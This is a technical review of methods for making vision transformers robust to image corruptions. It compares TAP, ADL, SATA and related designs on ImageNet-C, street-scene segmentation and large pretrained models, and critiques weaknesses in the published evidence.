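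Adversarial attacks gave the opposite ranking of budgets. Average accuracy under attack was 26.3 percent for DeiT-S, 32.5 percent with all tokens selected and 45.9 percent at the 20 percent budget. A design that performs well against attacks can therefore do worse than its baseline on corrupted images. The yes-or-no choice of tokens may make it harder for an attacker to compute useful gradients, which would raise accuracy under attack without making the model's attention more reliable.

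### Grouping tokens by spatial autocorrelation

*SATA* (2025) describes a method that leaves softmax alone and merges some of the tokens after attention. It works on a model that has already been trained. For each patch token, it averages all the numbers in the vector and standardizes these averages across the image, which gives one value z per token. The score of token i is then

I(i) = z_i × [sum of A(j,i) z_j over all j]

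This is a version of the local Moran's index, which geographers use to find places that resemble their surroundings. Here the attention weights determine which tokens count as surroundings. The score is high if token i receives attention mainly from tokens whose z is on the same side of the average as its own.

The method standardizes these scores and leaves tokens unchanged if their scores fall within a band around the mean. It divides the remaining tokens into two groups, matches each token in one group with its most similar token in the other, and averages the matched tokens. It does this in the last four of DeiT-Base's 12 blocks.

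The score doesn't detect overfocusing directly. If every row gives token i the same weight, the sum in the formula is that weight times the sum of all z values, which is 0 because the z values are standardized. A perfect vertical line therefore gets a score of 0 before the scores themselves are standardized. Merging could still reduce noise by averaging similar tokens, as pooling does.

*SATA* reports that adding its method to DeiT-Base lowers error on ImageNet-C for every corruption in its chart except snow, and that it also beats a Base-sized FAN. The chart covers all of the 15 standard corruptions but elastic distortion. The method needs no training, and the paper claims that it also sets a new state of the art on clean ImageNet images.

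The printed code contains an apparent error that could inflate these results. The number of tokens inside the band varies between images, but the code joins the selected tokens from a batch of 256 images into one list and cuts it into equal parts. If two images have 100 and 60 such tokens, each gets 80, and the second image receives 20 tokens that belong to the first.

Such mixing could raise accuracy if neighbouring images in a batch show the same class, because the model would receive extra evidence about the correct answer from the other images. Such batches are common when an evaluation reads ImageNet's validation images folder by folder. With randomly ordered images, the mixing should instead lower accuracy. Running the released code with one image per batch would prevent the mixing and show how much of the gain remains. Until someone does this, the ImageNet-C results are weak evidence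 that grouping tokens makes a model more robust.

### How the designs compare

The published comparisons mostly report accuracy and don't appear to measure how much attention changes between clean and corrupted images. They also use different datasets and scoring, so the methods can't be ranked.

| Design | Effect on concentration | Tested on | Result against its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly stochastic attention | limits every column sum to 1 | fog on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette | +0.2, −4.5 and +0.5 points of accuracy under fog |
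| Inhibited self-attention | removes low-scoring tokens, with more balanced attention among the rest | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ | lower relative mCE |
| Higher softmax temperature | flattens every row | adversarial patches | fewer successful attacks |
| Fibottention | limits how many patches can attend to any one patch | CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C | higher accuracy at every severity, but also much higher on clean images |
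| Foveation-guided selection | empties the columns of unselected tokens | ImageNet100-C | +1.8 points at half budget, +6.9 with all tokens |
| SATA | merges tokens after attention | ImageNet-C | lower error except on snow, possibly inflated by mixed batches |

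## Whether the gains carry over to other models, corruptions and tasks

TAP and ADL have the widest published tests of all the remedies. Guo and colleagues tested them on four architectures, 15 corruptions, two segmentation benchmarks and several other kinds of unusual images. They found gains in almost every case, though much larger ones for noise than for blur. The one independent test of ADL found no benefit, but it could easily have missed a small one. As for the other remedies, Mao and colleagues tried PAAS on three other small transformers, but always together with patch-wise augmentation. The ImageNet results for RSPC cover only RVT and FAN, and *Your Attention Matters* tests doubly stochastic attention on small models under fog.

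### Four transformers and a convolutional network

Guo and colleagues added TAP and ADL together to the Base versions of DeiT, Swin, RVT and FAN:

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | mCE, before → after | Reduction in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 82.0% → 82.4% | 48.5 → 46.6 | 1.9 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% → 84.0% | 54.4 → 51.9 | 2.5 |
| RVT-B | 82.6% → 83.1% | 46.8 → 44.7 | 2.1 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9% → 84.3% | 46.1 → 43.7 | 2.4 |

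Clean accuracy also rises in all four models. If 0.8 points of accuracy again count as one point of mCE, this rise accounts for 0.5 to 0.75 points of each model's mCE reduction, and the remaining 1.4 to 1.9 points are specific to corrupted images.

Guo and colleagues chose the number of TAP branches and the weight of ADL by their effect on FAN-B-Hybrid's ImageNet-C score, then used the same values for DeiT, Swin and RVT. This selection may have inflated FAN's gain more than the other models' gains, but those gains are about as large.

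Swin-B gains the most, which is surprising because its windows keep any token from dominating the whole image until the last stage. Perhaps a few tokens dominate each window, but Guo and colleagues show no attention maps for Swin. TAP could also help Swin by carrying information across window borders, if it averages over the whole grid. Swin's attention can't do this within a layer. Separate results for TAP and ADL would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results for Swin and DeiT cover only the combination.

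The choice of architecture affects mCE more than either method does. The four baselines span 8.3 points, over three times the largest gain, and Swin-B with both methods still does worse than plain DeiT-B. ConvNeXt-B has no attention, yet its mCE of 46.8 is about the same as RVT-B's. Unstable attention is therefore at most one of several reasons why image classifiers fail on corrupted images.

All four transformers are Base-sized and were trained only on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The group that invented the methods also produced the results, and it reports one figure per setting. DeiT-B's scores of 82.0 percent and 48.5 are exactly those that Mao and colleagues published in 2021, so Guo and colleagues may have copied them instead of retraining the model. Guo and colleagues trained their own models for 300 epochs with a batch size of 2,048. If the original DeiT-B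 training used a different batch size or differed in some other setting, part of the 1.9-point gain could come from that difference.

### Large gains on noise, small gains on blur

For FAN-B-Hybrid, Guo and colleagues list the error for each of the 15 corruptions. Averaging their figures within the four groups of ImageNet-C gives these reductions in corruption error:

| Group | Error without either method | Reduction with TAP | Reduction with ADL | Reduction with both |
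|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise (3 types) | 38.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| blur (4 types) | 54.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| weather (4 types) | 39.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| digital (4 types) | 50.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With both methods, the three noise types account for about 40 percent of the total reduction in error, and the four blur types account for about 15 percent. Blur starts with the highest error, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain its small gain.

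Error under Gaussian noise falls from 40.12 to 33.87, the result that Guo and colleagues emphasise. Error under pixelation falls slightly more, from 53.25 to 46.78. Error under defocus blur barely changes, from 51.58 to 51.29, and error under elastic distortion rises slightly, from 61.59 to 62.12.

Small changes on a single corruption may mean little. On frosted-glass blur, TAP alone raises the error from 63.96 to 65.07 and ADL alone to 64.27, but the two together lower it to 61.51. Either the methods interact, or the error on one corruption can vary by a few points between training runs. If runs vary that much, the changes on defocus blur and elastic distortion could be chance. The contrast between noise and blur is more reliable, because all three noise types improve by several points in every version.

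Training augmentation may also affect which corruptions improve. Guo and colleagues used the same augmentation as the original RVT and FAN. In *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical set for FAN models, which includes random changes to pixel values, erased regions, and blends of two images, and they compare such strong augmentation to the corruptions in robustness tests. The RVT-B baseline is probably the version whose augmentation adds faint Gaussian noise to some patches. The overlap between augmentation and test corruptions can't by itself explain a gain over a baseline with the same augmentation, but the gain might be different for a model trained without that augmentation.

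### Does TAP average out the noise?

TAP might help with noise simply because averaging reduces it. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect for pooling in general. If k values carry independent noise with variance σ², averaging them reduces the noise variance to σ²/k without introducing bias. Taking the maximum instead shifts the result upwards, because it tends to pick a value that noise has raised.

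For TAP, the reduction depends on how much of each neighbour goes into the new token. In the earlier example with four branches, the original token makes up 46.7 percent of the new one, and the 24 neighbours contribute 3.3, 2.2 or 1.1 percent each. If every token carries independent noise of the same size, the remaining share of the variance is the sum of the squared contributions:

0.467² + 8 × (0.033² + 0.022² + 0.011²) = 0.23

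The standard deviation of the noise falls to 48 percent (√0.23) of its original value. Averaging preserves the content that neighbouring tokens share, but it shrinks the differences between them along with the noise.

Kim and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet-50 on five small datasets with different kinds of pooling near the input, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. On all five datasets, accuracy was 1.2 to 18.4 points higher with average pooling than with nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps a single value from each window. These networks have no attention, so pooling can make a classifier more resistant to noise without steadying any attention map.

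The calculation probably overstates the effect in FAN-B-Hybrid. Its early convolutional stages and attention layers spread noise between positions, so the errors in neighbouring tokens are no longer independent and averaging cancels less of the noise. Kim and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise, so their experiments can't explain TAP's gains on pixelation or compression.

Still, TAP's results on ImageNet-C are much what smoothing would produce. Just over half of its total error reduction comes from noise, and its error rises on defocus and frosted-glass blur, where further averaging would remove detail that is already scarce. But the large gain on noise is weak evidence for smoothing, because ADL has a similar profile and gains even more on noise without averaging any tokens before attention. Defocus blur distinguishes the two methods better, since TAP raises the error by 1.1 points and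 ADL lowers it by 0.8, though such a small difference could be chance.

Smoothing probably accounts for some of TAP's gain, since even fixed 3 by 3 pooling achieves a little under half of it. Adding TAP to ConvNeXt-B would test this directly, because ConvNeXt-B has no attention, so any gain would have to come from something other than steadier attention. If ConvNeXt-B gained about as much on noise as FAN-B-Hybrid, steadier attention would not be needed to explain TAP's gain on noise.

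### Street scenes

Segmentation depends much more on local detail than classification does. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), where higher is better. For each class, such as road or pedestrian, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averages over the classes.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They tested them on Cityscapes-C, which adds 16 artificial corruptions, and on ACDC, which consists of real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow:

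| Model | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 82.2 | 67.3 | 60.6 |
| with TAP | 82.7 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| with ADL | 82.4 | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| with both | 82.9 | 69.7 | 63.6 |

In the scores that Guo and colleagues give for each corruption, noise again improves more than most other types. With both methods, the four noise types improve by an average of 6.1 points and the four blurs by 0.5. JPEG compression improves by 6.5 points, and the other digital and weather corruptions by between 0.6 and 2.4.

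TAP alone improves results on all four blurs in this test, including frosted glass, where the score rises from 64.3 to 66.6. On ImageNet-C, it worsened results on frosted glass and defocus. The difference may come from this test's larger token grid, where each average covers less of the picture and so removes less of the detail that matters. Alternatively, TAP's losses on blurred ImageNet images may have been partly chance.

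The ACDC results matter because the conditions are real rather than simulated with an image filter. The gain is 5.1 points at night, 3.7 in snow and 2.7 in rain, but only 0.5 in fog. Night photographs contain more sensor noise, which could explain why the gain is largest at night. But they also have low contrast and strong glare from headlights, and ACDC doesn't separate these effects.

The segmentation results aren't fully independent of the ImageNet results. Guo and colleagues started from their best ImageNet model, which was already more robust than the baseline before it was trained on street scenes. Zhao and colleagues improved the segmentation robustness of FAN models by up to 1.7 percent by changing only the pre-training labels, so robustness gained in pre-training can carry over to segmentation without any change to attention. Fine-tuning the TAP and ADL model without the ADL penalty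 would show how much the penalty adds during segmentation training.

### Other test sets and adversarial attacks

TAP and ADL also help on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, whose images nobody has corrupted, and on the artificially altered image sequences of ImageNet-P. The ImageNet-P column gives the flip rate, for which lower is better:

| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
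| RVT-B | 28.5% | 48.7% | 31.9 |
| with TAP and ADL | 32.7% | 50.2% | 29.6 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 39.6% | 52.7% | 31.3 |
| with TAP and ADL | 42.3% | 54.6% | 29.2 |

ADL alone does better than TAP alone on all three benchmarks in both models. ImageNet-P comes closest to testing stability, because it measures how often the prediction changes as an image changes slightly.

The gains on ImageNet-A are harder to explain by steadier attention, because its difficult photographs have no clean originals from which attention could have shifted. ADL and TAP may therefore improve the features more generally. For example, a model that draws on more patches might rely less on one misleading part of the picture. This would support the criticism of overfocusing, but not the claim that the gains come from resisting shifts in attention.

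Guo and colleagues report that FAN-B-Hybrid's accuracy against a five-step PGD attack rises from 30.5 percent to 31.4 with TAP, 31.8 with ADL and 32.2 with both. A five-step attack is weak, and a longer or better-tuned one could cause more errors. Even under this weak attack, the model with both methods loses more than 60 percent of its clean accuracy. The small gains are unsurprising because neither method trains on attacks, but they give no reason to count TAP or ADL as adversarial defences.

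### Tests by other researchers

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) tested ADL in a different setting, with hypotheses and thresholds registered in advance. The models were Small vision transformers that learned a 100-class subset of ImageNet while copying the attention maps of a teacher model, a masked autoencoder that had learned by filling in missing patches. Ponnock added ADL at weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, with three random seeds for each.

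The main score is accuracy on four sets of unusual images (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set) divided by ordinary accuracy. Ponnock compared models with and without ADL at equal ordinary accuracy:

| Weight of ADL | Change in similarity between rows | Change in the robustness score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.003 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.004 | +0.8 |
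| 1 | −0.010 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.025 | 0.0 |

ADL made the rows less alike, as intended, but robustness showed no trend. A small test on ImageNet-C gave a similar result. A model trained to the end without ADL kept 70.7 percent of its clean accuracy. Models from the same seed with ADL kept 71.0 percent at a weight of 1 and 69.5 percent at a weight of 3, although they didn't all train for the same number of epochs.

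This result doesn't refute Guo and colleagues, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs. ADL raises FAN-B-Hybrid's retention on ImageNet-C by about 1.5 points, while Ponnock's 95 percent intervals for the averages over seeds range from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points.

ADL also had little similarity to reduce. The students' row similarity was only 0.47 before ADL, compared with 0.58 for models that Ponnock trained from scratch without a teacher. A strong copying loss also kept the students' attention close to the teacher's. The largest ADL weight lowered the similarity by only about 5 percent, probably a much smaller change than the one that produced FAN-B-Hybrid's diagonal maps. Adding ADL to the models trained from scratch would have been a closer test.

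Ponnock also applied the penalty differently, to each head separately, and reports that the released code of Guo and colleagues averages the heads first, a detail their formula left unclear. When the penalty applies to each head, a few diagonal heads can't satisfy the loss for a whole layer, so the two versions may train different kinds of attention.

Ponnock also gives average values of attention stability, which the earlier papers on TAP, ADL and RSPC left out:

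| Training | Attention stability | Retention on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| copying the teacher's attention, full schedule | 0.81 | 70.7% to 71.2% |
| from scratch | 0.75 | 72.2% |
| fine-tuning the teacher | 0.74 | 75.5% |

The models with the steadiest attention keep the least accuracy under corruption. The retention figures in the last two rows come from one model each, and the three kinds of training differ in much more than attention. But this ranking is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found among their four versions of FAN-B-Hybrid, so attention stability can't serve as a general measure of robustness.

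In the same experiments, one student kept 64.5 percent of its accuracy on ImageNet-C when an automatic rule stopped its training at epoch 145, and 70.7 percent after all 300 epochs, though its row similarity hardly changed. Comparing two attention methods can therefore mislead if one model has trained for longer, which makes the uncertainty about Guo and colleagues' baselines more serious.

The closest outside support for TAP comes from *AdaNCA* (Xu, Zhang and Süsstrunk, 2024), a related design that inserts small modules between some of a transformer's layers. Each module mixes neighbouring tokens at several dilations, with weights that a two-layer convolutional network computes for every token. Xu and colleagues note that this network has the same design as TAP's predictor. They report better robustness in four architectures, with less than 3 percent more parameters. Their modules use learned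 convolutions instead of averages, repeat the mixing several times and update tokens at random during training, so the gains support the general idea of adaptive local mixing more than TAP itself. No other group appears to have retrained a model with and without TAP or PAAS to measure the effect on ImageNet-C.

### Large pretrained models

Models trained on far more data now make less than half as many errors on ImageNet-C as the best FAN model with TAP and ADL. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large image models by freezing each one and training only a simple linear classifier on its output. The first two rows here are models trained on ImageNet alone, for scale:

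| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| FAN-B-Hybrid with TAP and ADL | 84.3% | 43.7 |
| FAN-L-Hybrid with labels for each patch | 84.8% | 42.1 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |

The second row comes from Zhao and colleagues, who train one FAN model to label each patch and then use its labels to train another. They don't change the attention mechanism. Their model has 77 million parameters, compared with about 50 million for FAN-B-Hybrid, so the two rows don't show which method is better.

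The large models aren't directly comparable with FAN either. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters, and all the large models in the table process 1,024 patches per image instead of 196. But size alone doesn't explain the differences, because EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, has a much higher mCE than DINOv2, which has about 1 billion parameters and slightly lower clean accuracy. Training data and method seem to matter a great deal.

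DINOv2's score also weakens the case that concentrated attention makes a model fragile. Its largest version, the one in this table, concentrates attention on a few tokens with or without registers, yet its mCE is almost 20 points below that of FAN-B-Hybrid with TAP and ADL. A model can therefore have concentrated attention and still have a low error rate on corrupted images, though DINOv2 might do even better if its attention were more even.

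No published work appears to apply PAAS, TAP or ADL to models of this kind. If TAP and ADL lowered DINOv3's mCE by the same proportion as FAN-B-Hybrid's, about 5 percent, the gain would be one point. PAAS would be awkward to add, since 1,024 tokens require about a million multipliers per head in every layer. TAP would be easier, because a trained model could start with all the weight on the unchanged branch, which would keep its output the same at first. It could then learn how much to average during fine-tuning. A control model would need the same fine-tuning without TAP, because further training can change robustness by itself.
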